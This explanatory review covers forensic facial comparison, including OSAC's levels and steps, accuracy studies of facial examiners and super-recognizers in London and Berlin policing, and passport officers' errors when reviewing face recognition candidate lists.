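OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed standard from a U.S. body that develops rules for forensic work, divides face comparison into three levels of rigor. An assessment is a quick look, such as a border officer's check of a traveller. A review takes more care, may leave a written record, and is usually the level needed for police work on investigative leads. An examination is the most thorough, and examiners carry it out mainly for cases that may reach a court. Depending on the level, the work includes some or all of four steps: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification.

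During analysis, the examiner decides whether each image shows enough detail to be worth comparing, and notes what the lighting, angle, expression or blur may have hidden. *Forensic Facial Image Comparison* (Dutot, Nordbjærg and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise for six examiners at border and immigration agencies in three countries. It recommends that examiners analyse every image before comparing any, because someone who has just studied a suspect's clear photograph may start to see its details in a blurred still. The agencies also try to keep information about the investigation from the examiner, though at one agency an examiner worked with full knowledge of the case because there was nobody else to handle it.

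Examiners then compare the faces feature by feature, a method called morphological analysis. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG) advises them to cover the entire face and publishes lists of features with terms for describing them, according to *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (Hahn, Phillips and colleagues, 2026). For an ear, examiners compare the shape, position and relative size of each part, such as the lobe and the outer rim. They also compare scars, tattoos and other marks. The standards organisation ASTM has its own version of the list, which orders the features from the top of the face to the bottom, not by importance. OSAC advises against labels such as "round face" or "Roman nose", which many training courses teach, because different observers apply them differently.

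In the evaluation, the examiner decides how much weight to give each observation. Differences that age, pose or lighting could have produced in one person are weak evidence, as are similarities that many people share. The examiner then gives a graded conclusion, but the profession has no standard scale. All three agencies in the exercise by Dutot and colleagues used seven points, from +3 (strongest support that the images show the same person) through 0 (inconclusive) to −3 (strongest support that they show different people), but their wording differed. In English translation, one agency's +2 is "moderate support" and its +3 "strong support", while another's +2 is "strong support" and its +3 "very strong support". A judge therefore needs to know which laboratory wrote a report to interpret "strong support".

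Finally, a colleague checks the conclusion. Under the OSAC guide, this step should be part of every examination, but it is optional in a review and rare in an assessment. The colleague may review the first examiner's opinion or analyse the images independently. Independent analysis is probably the better check, because someone who knows the first answer may be inclined to agree with it.

### Why examiners stopped measuring faces

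Some examiners used to compare faces by photo-anthropometry. They measured distances and angles between points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes, and compared the figures from two photographs. These figures depend on the camera as well as the face, so they are less objective than they look. Turning the head 20 degrees to one side leaves vertical distances in the picture unchanged but shortens the distance between the eyes by about 6%, because the cosine of 20 degrees is 0.94. In a still with 20 pixels between the pupils, misplacing one point by one pixel adds an error of 5%. Errors of that size could make two photographs of the same man seem to show different men, or hide a real difference between two men.

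To rule out such effects, an examiner would need to know the focal length, the lens distortion and the distance from camera to face, and both pictures would have to be taken under the same controlled conditions. Security footage rarely allows this. OSAC also cites two studies in which measurements gave inconsistent or misleading results. In the earlier one, from 2007, the method failed even with high-quality photographs. OSAC now rules out photo-anthropometry at all three levels of comparison. It accepts superimposition, in which the examiner lays one image over the other, only as an aid to feature comparison and only for pictures taken from the same viewpoint. *Expert facial comparison evidence*, a 2015 critique of "facial mapping" in criminal trials, concludes that many of the techniques practitioners used were unreliable.

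OSAC's main argument for morphological analysis is that the profession accepts it, "based on the collective experience of facial comparison practitioners". Experience is weak support, because passport officers have plenty of it too and it doesn't make them accurate. Viciano and Capasso (2021) also call the standardisation details from FISWG and its European counterpart vague. Examiners' claim to expertise therefore has to rest on their test performance.

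### Five groups, four algorithms and 20 pairs

Phillips and colleagues tested 57 forensic facial examiners from five continents. They also tested 13 super-recognizers and 30 facial reviewers, who were professionals trained in faster, less rigorous comparisons and were better prepared than many people who check software matches. The comparison groups were 53 fingerprint examiners, who had forensic training but no expertise in faces, and 31 undergraduates.

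The researchers started with 9,307 photographs of 507 people, taken indoors and outdoors at the University of Notre Dame during one academic year. They picked difficult pairs in three stages, based on errors made first by algorithms from 2006, then by high-scoring students, and then by examiners who had only 30 seconds per pair. Eight of the final 20 pairs came from a set that the 2006 algorithms had got entirely wrong, scoring the same-person pairs as less similar than the different-person pairs. The test had 12 same-person pairs and eight different-person pairs, an uneven split that prevented participants from working out the last answers by elimination.

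The students took the test in a single session, while everyone else had three months to complete it. Facial examiners and reviewers worked in their own laboratories with their usual tools, so they could spend as long on a pair as they would on a real case. All participants rated each pair from +3 ("the observations strongly support that it is the same person") to −3, with wording modelled on examiners' own scales.

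| Group | People | Median AUC | Better than 95% of students | More accurate than the best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% | 35% |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% | 13% |
| Super-recognizers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% | 23% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% | not reported |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | – | – |

Accuracy rose quickly across the four algorithms. The 2015 algorithm had an AUC of 0.68, the same as the median student, and the 2016 algorithm reached 0.76. Two algorithms from 2017 scored 0.85 and 0.96, and the better one improved further when the researchers averaged its scores with an examiner's ratings. The comparison is now historical, since the newest algorithms in it date from 2017.

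Facial examiners, professional reviewers and super-recognizers were all significantly more accurate than the fingerprint examiners and the students. Facial examiners had the highest median accuracy, but the differences among the three specialist groups were not significant, so the study does not show that facial examiners are better than the other two.

The fingerprint examiners are a better comparison group than the students, who had less time and probably less reason to try hard. The fingerprint examiners had the same three months as the facial examiners and also compare images for a living, yet their median was 0.17 lower. *Jack of all trades, master of one*, a 2024 study of 85 face, fingerprint and firearms examiners, similarly found that each group was best in its own field but also beat novices in the others. Facial examiners therefore seem to have some skill specific to faces and some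 that applies to comparing images in general.

### A wide spread within each group

Individual scores overlapped widely between groups, which the medians don't show. At least one examiner, one facial reviewer and one super-recognizer scored below the median student. Every group except the students, fingerprint examiners included, had at least one person who made no errors.

The test had only 20 pairs, so part of that spread must be luck. Each person's AUC comes from comparing their rating of each of the 12 mated pairs with their rating of each of the eight non-mated pairs, which gives 96 comparisons. An otherwise perfect participant who rated one non-mated pair above all the mated ones would lose 12 comparisons and score 0.875, below the examiners' median. The best algorithm and the median examiner differ by about three comparisons, so replacing one pair could have reversed their order.

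However, bad luck with one pair cannot explain the weakest results. To score below the median student, an examiner had to get more than 30 of the 96 comparisons wrong, which takes at least three badly misjudged pairs. Being an examiner therefore does not guarantee above-average accuracy.

### Errors made with high confidence

An examiner who wrongly says that the evidence strongly supports a match can help convict an innocent person. Examiners in the 2018 test rarely made this error. They gave the top rating of +3 to 0.9% of pairs showing different people (about four of 456 judgments), with an upper 95% confidence limit of 2.2%. They gave the lowest rating of −3 to 1.8% of pairs showing the same person (about 12 of 684 judgments), with an upper limit of 3.0%. Students made such errors far more often.

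Caution accounts for some of the difference. As a group, facial examiners, facial reviewers and fingerprint examiners used the two extreme ratings less often than students and super-recognizers. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) also found that examiners used the whole scale and agreed with one another more than super-recognizers did. This restraint is useful in itself to a court because a witness who reserves +3 for clear cases gives the jury more information than one who is always certain.

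The 0.9% is the share of non-mated pairs that received +3, but a court needs to know what share of +3 opinions are wrong. Suppose an examiner gives +3 to half the mated pairs and 0.9% of the non-mated ones. About 2% of her +3 opinions will be wrong if half her cases are mated, and about 14% if only one in ten is. The 0.9% also does not apply to weaker conclusions, which are common. In the exercise run by Dutot and colleagues, all six examiners gave +2 to the mated comparison and −2 to the non-mated one.

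### Do examiners look at faces differently?

White, Phillips and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptual expertise in forensic facial image comparison*, had already tested 27 examiners at a FISWG meeting at the FBI academy in Virginia. The examiners averaged seven years' experience. The researchers compared them with 32 students and with 14 other attendees, mostly managers, technical experts and administrators, who knew about face comparison but did not do it regularly.

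In the main test, participants judged 84 upright and 84 upside-down pairs of faces, first for two seconds each and about an hour later for 30 seconds each. People normally recognize a face from a rapid impression of the whole. Turning the face upside down disrupts that impression but should interfere less with comparing separate features. Inversion reduced the students' accuracy more than the examiners'. The researchers had expected it to harm examiners most, because people who are exceptionally good at remembering faces usually lose more accuracy when faces are inverted.

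Examiners also gained more from extra time. At two seconds they were more accurate than the students but not significantly more accurate than the other attendees. At 30 seconds they were more accurate than both groups, and their lead over the students had grown. With 30 seconds per upright pair, an average examiner had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.69 for an algorithm of the time. Examiners still misjudged about 7% of these pairs.

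Both results fit the idea that examiners rely on slow feature comparison, but the evidence has gaps. The other attendees did not regularly compare faces, yet inversion did not appear to reduce their accuracy more than the examiners', though there were only 14 people in this group. Everyone had also seen the same pairs before the 30-second test, so the effect of longer viewing can't be separated from that of a second look. White and colleagues thought the groups probably differed in motivation too, but doubted that this explained everything, since police and passport officers presumably also want to do well and still perform like students.

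Eye tracking has not revealed a distinctive method among examiners. In *Facial comparison behaviour of forensic facial examiners*, Claydon, Fysh and colleagues (2022) recorded the eye movements of five British examiners, eight fingerprint analysts and 30 students during a test with 20 difficult pairs and no time limit. The examiners averaged 76%, the fingerprint analysts 61% and the students 60%. Four of the examiners took around half a minute per pair, while the students took seven seconds. The fingerprint analysts were almost as slow as the examiners but scored about the same as the students. The examiners divided their attention among the parts of the face much as the students did. Perhaps they look at the same places but judge what they see better.

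Only two of the five examiners were significantly better than both comparison groups at telling whether a pair of faces belonged to the same person. The examiners' scores ranged from 65% to 85%, but a person whose true accuracy is 76% would score within that range on 20 pairs about four times in five, so the test was too short to show which of the five were really better. Some of them had as little as six months' experience in the job.

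A 2026 experiment by Hahn and colleagues suggests that trained specialists can often match a face using a single feature. Twenty-seven face specialists from U.S. federal agencies saw clear photographs of two people and a covered photograph of one of them. They uncovered the third photograph one feature at a time and lost points for each feature after the first. When free to choose, they decided after one feature in 76% of trials and were right about 95% of the time. They mostly chose ears, and participants were right in 93% of the trials where they saw only ears. The other features specialists preferred were not consistently the most useful. In the few trials where participants relied on foreheads alone, they were as accurate as with ears, but specialists rarely picked foreheads.

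The study had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that novices would do worse. The covered photograph always showed one of the two people, so guessing would have been right half the time. In a real case, an examiner often has one suspect and has to consider that the picture shows someone else.

### What the tests support in court

About half the examiners in the 2015 study had testified on image comparisons, according to the UNSW Forensic Psychology Lab's *Face Identification by Forensic Experts*. Such a witness can fairly say, on the evidence above, that examiners as a group are more accurate than untrained people on reasonably clear pictures. A juror who compares the same two photographs without help will usually do worse than an examiner. However, the witness cannot use the group's results to prove their own accuracy.

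The tests also do not show how often examiners are wrong in casework. Participation was voluntary, and examiners who doubt their ability may be less willing to take part. David White, who led the 2015 study, cautioned in UNSW's *Study forensic examiners pass face matching test* (2015) that the people photographed for it looked straight at high-resolution cameras in good light, which is often not the case in surveillance footage. The 2018 photographs were also roughly frontal and taken with a good camera.

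When a suspect comes from a face recognition search, the same similarities are weaker evidence of identity, because an innocent person at the top of a candidate list may resemble the culprit more closely than anyone in the 2018 test's pool of 507 people. The OSAC guide does not cover the use of algorithms, so it gives examiners no advice on how to allow for this.

Examiners have reasonable replies to some of these doubts. The 2015 tests made them decide quickly, without their tools, and didn't let them reject an image as unsuitable. In casework they can refuse a poor image or call the result inconclusive, and a colleague can check their work. They may therefore perform better in casework than in the tests. The 2018 test removed the time limit and let examiners use their tools, but it still measured individuals working on images the researchers had chosen, not a laboratory that selects its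 cases and checks its conclusions.

Proficiency tests could fill part of this gap. Collaborative Testing Services, a commercial provider, and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes both run them for face comparison, but Dutot and colleagues note that the published results do not cover the methods participants used. In their own exercise, published as a preprint in January 2026, they tried to examine methods as well as answers. One agency included the test in its ordinary workload without telling its examiners, which imitates casework better than an announced test does.

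All six examiners reached the right conclusion in both comparisons. Even if their 12 answers counted as independent, a perfect result would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 22%. The agencies meet regularly to align their procedures, so their agreement is weak evidence of how laboratories elsewhere would perform. In their notes on the mated comparison, three examiners recorded the facial marks as different and three as inconclusive. Those who saw a difference attributed it to poor image quality and gave it little or no weight. They were right to do so, but an examiner who wrongly believed that two photographs showed the same man could dismiss a real difference in the same way.

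At a 2020 workshop, researchers, lawyers, police and government staff agreed on a stricter standard for calling somebody an expert. The resulting report, *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise* (White, Towler and colleagues, 2020), recommends basing expert status only on proven superior performance at tasks like those the person claims to be good at, not on training or years of service. A court that adopted this rule would ask witnesses for their test scores on images similar to those in the case.

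Such scores can identify weak examiners, but they cannot easily show that an examiner's error rate is low. To show with 95% confidence that an examiner wrongly matches fewer than 1% of pairs showing different people, a laboratory would need the examiner to judge about 300 such pairs without a mistake. Examiners in the 2018 study agreed to compare 20 pairs in three months. At that pace, the test would take nearly four years.

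## Super-recognizers in police work

Forensic facial examiners train for years to compare faces slowly. London's Metropolitan Police instead looked among its roughly 48,000 officers and staff for naturally gifted super-recognizers and gave them time to study pictures of unidentified suspects. Tests show that the force found some, but there is much less evidence on how often they make mistakes at work.

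### How London found its super-recognizers

*CCTV and the super-recognisers* (Davis, 2021) describes the Metropolitan Police's super-recognizer program. Davis is a psychologist who tested many of the officers and advised the force. The police had set up a website with pictures of wanted suspects, and managers noticed that about 25 people were making a large share of the identifications. After the London riots of August 2011, police identified about 4,000 people from images, while the face recognition software of the time identified one. Twenty officers whom Davis's team had tested that April made 600 of the identifications.

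The force grouped its most successful identifiers in an informal pool, which had about 140 members by 2015. The pool made about 9,000 of the force's 13,000 identifications between April 2013 and December 2015, according to *Investigating predictors of superior face recognition ability in police super-recognisers* (Davis, Lander and colleagues, 2016). This share probably overstates the members' talent, because the force gave them priority in viewing the images. Most were also front-line officers who recognized local offenders they already knew, which is much easier than matching strangers.

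By the summer of 2015, the force also had a small full-time unit at New Scotland Yard. Most of its members were top scorers on tests that Davis's team had put on the police intranet in December 2013 for an undergraduate project. The team wanted to find out whether the computer system could run such tests, and did not intend them to measure ability accurately. Nearly 1,500 staff started the tests, and senior managers later asked for a list of the best scorers.

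The unit compared images from unsolved crimes to find the same stranger in several of them. In one case, members identified the same thief in 40 images recorded over almost three years, and he confessed. They also searched footage for suspects' movements and looked for known offenders in crowds. In its first 18 months, the unit made 2,250 identifications, a quarter of the force's total.

### What tests of the London officers found

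Robertson, Noyes and colleagues (2016), in *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers*, tested four men from the unit in their shared office. The men averaged 95.8% on the short Glasgow Face Matching Test, compared with 81.3% for the police trainees in the published norms. They averaged 90.3% on a harder test, which used pictures of male models with widely varying hair, clothes and lighting, compared with 73.6% for a group of students. The third test used coarse, pixelated pictures of celebrities and their professional lookalikes. For celebrities they knew well, the officers were right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for students.

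These leads of 14 to 20 percentage points are far larger than the gains from any training course described above. However, only four officers were tested, and *Solving the Border Control Problem* questions the motivation of the students who made up two of the comparison groups. The police trainees are a better comparison, and the officers had a large lead over them too.

Davis and colleagues tested 36 members of the wider pool, each of whom had identified at least 15 suspects within a year. The comparison groups were 143 members of the public and ten civilians who had already qualified as super-recognizers on a memory test. In one task, participants saw a man's face for five seconds and then looked for him among ten others. The officers picked the right man in 72% of the arrays that included him and rejected 73% of those that did not, compared with 63% and 60% for the public. On the Glasgow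 test, the officers were right on 96% of mated and 93% of non-mated pairs, compared with 89% on both for the public. The public volunteers had agreed to up to two hours of unpaid face tests and scored above the published norms, so the officers' lead over the general population is probably larger.

As a group, the officers did about as well as the civilian super-recognizers. Of the 36 officers, 32 scored above the public's average across the four face tests, but only 11 were above it by a statistically significant margin. Some of the others told the researchers they had often identified suspects by their clothing, gait or tattoos. Some of the weakest scorers had mostly identified people they knew well, sometimes the same person several times. A long record of identifications is therefore poor evidence that an officer can match strangers' faces.

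### Where to draw the line

Russell, Duchaine and Nakayama introduced the term "super-recognizer" in a 2009 study of four people who claimed to be unusually good with faces. All four did better than any of the 25 people in the comparison group, both at recognizing celebrities from old photographs and at learning new faces. The researchers described the four as about as far above average with faces as people with developmental prosopagnosia (lifelong face blindness) are below it. Later researchers have mostly treated super-recognizers as the top end of a continuous range of ability, so any cut-off is a matter of convention.

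A common convention defines a super-recognizer as someone who scores at least two standard deviations above the average, which about 2% of people do if scores follow a bell curve. None of the four London officers reached that threshold on the test with male models. They averaged about 1.5 standard deviations above the students, and their scores were too close together for any of them to have reached two. On the short Glasgow test, two standard deviations above the trainees' average would be slightly more than 100%, so nobody could qualify.

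Researchers have most often used the extended Cambridge Face Memory Test, in which participants learn six men's faces and then pick them out from sets of three in increasingly poor images. Guessing would give about 34 correct answers out of 102. Many studies require at least 90. The psychologist Meike Ramon requires only 85, but combines this test with two others that do not depend on memory. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, give the cut-offs:

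| Test | Task | Score that counts as superior |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Cambridge Face Memory Test | Learn six faces, then recognize them in ever poorer images | At least 85 of 102 |
| Yearbook Test | Match young faces with photographs taken about 25 years later | At least 15 of 35 |
| Facial Identity Card Sorting Test | Sort 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities by person | An error score of 0 or 1 |

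The third test uses the card-sorting task that British students found so hard in the experiment by Jenkins and colleagues.

### Luck in a single high score

A high score reflects both ability and luck, such as a few correct guesses or a set of faces that happened to suit the participant. People who do exceptionally well on one test usually have less luck on the next, so their scores tend to fall back towards the average, an effect known as regression to the mean.

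Suppose a test has an average score of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between people's scores on two versions of it is 0.7. The expected second score is then:

70 + 0.7 × (first score − 70)

An officer who scores 90 on the first version of the test can expect to score about 84 on the second. If 1,000 officers take the first version, about 23 will reach 90, but only about seven of those will do so again on the second. The other 16 are probably still good, since a score of 84 beats about 92% of officers, but a force that picked all 23 based on their first scores would overestimate their ability.

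Choosing officers for their past identifications has the same weakness, because an officer's record depends partly on which suspects happened to appear in the images he saw. The Psychologist, a publication of the British Psychological Society, pointed this out when discussing the London pool.

More testing reduces the influence of luck. In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, researchers gave 1,600 Australian police officers three tests, then recruited 38 high scorers and tested them ten more times. The group remained well above average, but individual accuracy varied. Stricter selection criteria reduced this variation.

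### Good at one task, ordinary at another

Some people's scores differ between tests too consistently to be luck. One civilian in the study by Davis and colleagues had scored at least 93% on the memory test, but did so badly on the Glasgow test that the researchers suspected a mistake. They retested him months later, and he did no better. He seems to have had an excellent memory for faces but not to have been good at comparing two faces side by side. Ramon and Vowels describe an earlier study in which three of the six people who had qualified on the memory test were exceptional only at memory.

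In *Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance on independent measures*, Stantić, Pounder and colleagues (2025) report that super-recognizers, as a group, have an advantage on separate tests of face perception, memory and matching. But an employer has to choose individuals, and different jobs need different skills. Someone who checks software matches has both pictures on the screen and needs to be good at matching, while an officer who looks for wanted people in a crowd has to remember their faces. Searching footage also takes sustained attention. According to Davis, some police officers with outstanding memory scores did relatively poorly in a test where participants looked for actors in video of busy London tourist sites.

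Finding the right person and rejecting the wrong one can also be separate strengths. *The consistency of superior face recognition skills in police officers* reports that, among 30 officers tested, those who performed best when the target was present were not the best when the target was absent. A force that selects reviewers by how many targets they find could therefore miss the people who are best at rejecting false matches.

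### Real police images in Berlin

The Berlin police and Ramon developed a test called beSure from the force's own material. Ramon is also a scientific adviser to the force, so she has an interest in the test's success. It has five parts and 229 trials, which range from comparing two clear portraits to finding people in uncontrolled images and video. The wrong answers are people whom an open-source face recognition algorithm would have mistaken for the target, so a high scorer avoids at least some of the errors that software makes. This makes beSure more relevant to reviewing software matches than tests whose lookalikes people chose by eye, although other algorithms make different errors.

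In 2021 the force invited all of its 17,767 officers to take the three laboratory tests in the table. Fewer than 2,000 completed any one of them, and only 270 completed all three and all five parts of beSure. Of the 270, 68 met Ramon's laboratory criteria for super-recognizers. They did better than the other 202 on every part of beSure, by 0.42 to 1.34 standard deviations, with the largest lead on the hardest part.

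The laboratory tests therefore predict performance with real police images, but some officers who had not met the laboratory criteria did extremely well on beSure. Ramon and Vowels trained a computer model to work out from officers' beSure results who had met the criteria. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy for super-recognizers and for the other officers, was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Selecting officers by the laboratory tests and by beSure would thus produce overlapping but different groups.

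Ramon and Vowels suggest that the officers may have tried harder with images that resembled those they see at work. The officers had also taken the laboratory tests first, when many had never done anything similar. The 270 were persistent volunteers, and the force had not invited people who did poorly on all three laboratory tests to continue. The results may therefore not apply to a typical police force. The test also measures accuracy on a screen. Ramon and Vowels say long-term studies of officers at work are still needed to decide which selection method is better.

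### Fast super-recognizers and slow examiners

*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, the 2023 study by Towler and colleagues, includes the most detailed comparison of super-recognizers and examiners. In one part, seven super-recognizers took tests that other researchers had already given to examiners and students. They did very well after seeing a pair of faces for only two seconds, too little time for examiners to show their full advantage. On a task modelled on choosing from a software candidate list, super-recognizers averaged 76%, examiners 69% and students 46%. The difference between super-recognizers and examiners was not significant.

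In the larger part of the study, 37 super-recognizers and 16 examiners took a proficiency test that European forensic institutes had used in 2018. The test had 13 pairs of images showing the same person and seven showing different people, all of the kind found in good-quality casework. Participants answered on an 11-point scale from −5 (extremely strong support for different people) to +5 (extremely strong support for the same person).

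| | Examiners | Super-recognizers |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Average time reported for the whole test | 8.7 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Answers of "inconclusive" | 9.1% | 0.3% |
| Criterion (c) | −0.10 | −1.08 |
| Share of errors that were "same person" answers of +4 or +5 | 0% | 31.8% |

Examiners and super-recognizers were about equally accurate, and both beat the novices, whose average AUC was 0.76. Examiners took about 26 minutes per pair and super-recognizers about three. The super-recognizers leaned strongly towards answering "same", and nearly a third of their errors were confident false matches, the kind most likely to mislead a jury. Examiners made no such errors, but 16 examiners judging seven non-mated pairs each had only 112 opportunities to make one, so their true rate could still be nearly 3%.

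Examiners may be more careful because they know that a false match can lead to a wrongful conviction. Experience in police work alone does not seem to produce this caution, since the police super-recognizers in the sample were even more inclined to answer "same" than the civilians were.

Hahn and colleagues at the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared the caution and agreement of examiners and super-recognizers in the 2018 comparison test. Examiners were more cautious. Their most common answers were +2 for photos of the same person and −2 for photos of different people, while super-recognizers' were +3 and −3. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between two members of the same group averaged 0.48 for examiners and 0.26 for super-recognizers, so a super-recognizer's opinion depends more on which individual gives it than an examiner's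 does.

In the NIST data, super-recognizers made high-confidence errors more often on mated pairs, rejecting true matches, but in the European test their confident errors tended to be false matches. With only 13 super-recognizers in one study and 20 pairs in each, either pattern could depend on the people or pictures chosen. In either case, a court or an investigator should not give a super-recognizer's "certain" the same weight as an examiner's.

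### What super-recognizers look at

The two-second results suggest that super-recognizers take in a face at a glance, as most people do with faces they know, instead of comparing features one by one. *Information sampling differences supporting superior face identity processing ability* describes a test of this in which super-recognizers and a small group of examiners see faces only through small apertures, so they have to build up each face from pieces. If super-recognizers rely more than examiners on a rapid impression of the whole face, the restriction should hurt their performance more.

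Super-recognizers' skill may extend beyond human faces. The seven studied by Towler and colleagues were better than average at matching fingerprints and the faces of other primates, though their advantage with human faces was about three times as large. Davis and colleagues found no reliable advantage in remembering flowers. Super-recognizers also differ from one another. The 68 in Berlin had more similar patterns of scores across the eight tests than officers of middling ability did, but each still had their own strengths and weaknesses. One description of how super-recognizers see faces may therefore not fit them all.

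### Leads, evidence and the review of software matches

The strongest case for using super-recognizers is to produce leads. A large force probably employs many without knowing it. Davis estimated that the Metropolitan Police had between 480 and 960, assuming a rate of 1% to 2%. One member of the London unit had never identified a suspect from an image before she took the tests, but she later spotted a man in a rush-hour crowd who was wanted for serial sexual assaults. Testing costs little compared with years of mentoring, and super-recognizers work fast enough to search large numbers of images.

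It is harder to say how accurate super-recognizers are on duty. Davis reports that 73% of the London super-recognizers' identifications led to criminal charges, 13% were known errors, and the remaining 14% led to no charge for various reasons. Police caught most of the known errors during case review or investigation, but the true error rate may be higher because some mistakes may have gone unnoticed. Around 70% of suspects confessed when officers showed them the footage, which supports many of the identifications, though a confession is not certain proof. There was also no comparison group of ordinary officers who had the same images and the same time to study them.

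Controlled evidence with real crime footage is also limited. Before the Berlin study, Ramon and Vowels knew of only one experiment that had tested super-recognizers on real police material. The super-recognizers did better than the comparison group, but most of them were civilians, and each participant watched four video sequences and made five decisions.

Agencies that want to hire super-recognizers also have no agreed definition to apply. Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021), in *When two fields collide*, trace this to two groups of researchers with different aims, one studying how face recognition works and the other looking for useful police staff. People qualified as super-recognizers for the 2018 comparison test through various earlier tests or because they already worked in that role, so two people with the same title may have passed very different tests or none.

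Some researchers who design these tests also consult for the organisations that use them. Ramon and Vowels criticise Davis's group for using some tests that had no published procedures or norms. Employers cannot judge a certificate from such a test because they do not know how many ordinary people would have passed. Private tests can be good, but employers need independent evidence that they are.

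Courts also have difficulty with evidence from super-recognizers. English law allows a witness who already knows a suspect to identify him from footage, and lawyers can question how well the witness knows him. An expert can give an opinion about a stranger but has to defend their training and methods. A super-recognizer who matches two images of a stranger fits neither role well, because the claim rests on seeing a likeness that others may not see. Davis advises officers never to say in court that they are super-recognizers, because the term could prejudice a jury.

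In 2018 the British government's Forensic Science Regulator, Gillian Tully, accepted that super-recognizers could help investigations but said that their work was not forensic science. According to Davis, she objected that they worked inside police units and were not independent, that they studied photographs of known suspects before watching the footage, and that their method had not been validated and had no known error rates. Seeing the suspect's photograph first can bias even an accurate officer, so high test scores address only some of these objections.

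Towler and colleagues propose that super-recognizers screen the results of database searches and pass suspected matches to examiners for independent comparison. They argue that super-recognizers rarely miss a target and that further investigation can often rule out their false matches quickly. That works only if investigators treat the match as unproven, which the Detroit police did not do in the case of Robert Williams. Ramon and Vowels add that researchers have barely studied how super-recognizers perform with help from an algorithm. Before assigning them to review software matches, a force should at least test them on candidate lists that don't include the target, because a reviewer who tends to answer "same" can make the wrong person a suspect.

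## Choosing from a candidate list in passport fraud checks

In most of the tests described so far, people compared two photographs. A passport officer checking for fraud has to compare an applicant with a list of candidates. In the main study of this task, ordinary officers got about half the lists wrong.

At the Australian Passport Office, software compares the photograph on each application with all the passport photographs on file and lists the most similar ones, according to *Improving face identification with specialist teams*. An officer then checks whether any of them shows the applicant under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) published the first test of how well people check lists from a working system of this kind in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*.

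### Eight faces from a database of a million

The researchers used real passport application photographs of Australians who had agreed to their use in research. For each applicant, commercial software searched a database of more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar pictures of other people. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar of the eight with a photograph from the applicant's previous passport application. Participants saw the applicant's new photograph above the eight candidates, which were in random order. They could pick one candidate or answer that the applicant was not among them, and nobody told them how often the applicant would appear.

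In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists with no time limit. They were right on 45.1% of the lists for applicants in their forties, 41.1% for those aged 14 to 22 and 39.0% for children aged six to 13. The younger applicants' earlier photographs were more recent, about six years old on average compared with almost ten for the adults, but a growing face changes faster. Students were less likely to find younger applicants who were on the list, but age made little difference when the applicant was absent.

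The second experiment compared untrained people with two groups of passport staff. Everyone judged 180 lists and had at most 18 seconds for each.

| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Ordinary passport officers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The ordinary officers checked an average of 60 candidate lists per working day and had worked at the office for an average of 8.2 years. Yet they were not measurably more accurate than the untrained group, and within each group of staff, accuracy was unrelated to length of service. Individual staff members' accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%.

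Someone who rejected every list without looking would have scored 50%, slightly more than the ordinary officers, but would have caught no fraud. The officers did better than random guessing, which would be right only 11% of the time with nine possible answers.

The examiners' lead of 21 percentage points is large, but only seven took part. The 95% confidence interval for their average, calculated from the published standard deviation, runs from about 54% to 85%. The time limit may also have lowered their scores. They had two seconds for each of the nine photographs on the screen, and examiners in other tests gained most when they had more time. The super-recognizers who averaged 76% in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* took a test of the same design.

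### Missing the target, picking the wrong person, accepting a stranger

When the applicant is on the list, a reviewer can err by rejecting everyone or by picking the wrong person. When the applicant is not on the list, the only possible error is to pick someone. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), written by one of the study's researchers, reports that the average person chose the wrong face 40% of the time. If that figure covers lists with and without the applicant, wrong choices made up about three quarters of all errors.

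White and colleagues describe error rates as similar on target-present and target-absent lists, so untrained people and ordinary officers accepted a stranger on roughly half the target-absent lists. Combined with the 40% figure, this suggests that on target-present lists they picked the wrong person about three times in ten and missed the applicant about two times in ten. These are estimates from rounded figures.

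Examiners correctly rejected lists without the applicant about 25 percentage points more often than the other groups did. When the applicant was on the list, examiners chose the right face about 18 points more often, nearly all because they chose a wrong face less often. They wrongly rejected these lists about as often as the other groups did. Their skill therefore seems to lie in telling similar faces apart rather than in recognizing one face across a ten-year gap.

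This matters because ordinary officers check the lists and flag suspicious cases, which the examiners then study in detail. If an officer wrongly flags an honest applicant, the case gets a second look from someone better at rejecting lookalikes. If the officer misses a real match, the case doesn't reach an examiner by this route, and the applicant may well get the passport. If the officer flags the wrong candidate on a list that also contains the right one, an examiner who goes back to the full list may find the real match. An examiner who checks only the flagged candidate will correctly reject it and could clear a fraudulent application.

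White and colleagues conclude that agencies should estimate the combined accuracy of face recognition software and its users by halving the software's benchmark accuracy. In a test on 1.6 million police photographs, the software used in their study placed the right person among the top eight candidates in about 90% of searches. If users then pick that person half the time, the software and its users together find the right person in about 45% of searches.

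That estimate assumes that officers behave at work as they did in the test. Far fewer than half of real lists contain a match, which changes how people decide. An officer who reviewed 60 lists a day and accepted a stranger on half of them would flag about 30 innocent applicants daily, which no office could sustain. Officers are probably more reluctant to choose anyone at work, so the test's false acceptance rate is not a reliable estimate for real applications.

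### Lookalikes chosen by software

People made errors about 30% of the time on the ten-face arrays that Bruce and colleagues used in 1999, although those arrays contained more faces than the passport lists. The age of the passport photographs explains part of the higher error rate on the passport lists, but not why people did so badly when the applicant was absent from the list. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the closer lookalikes that the software could find among more than a million photographs.

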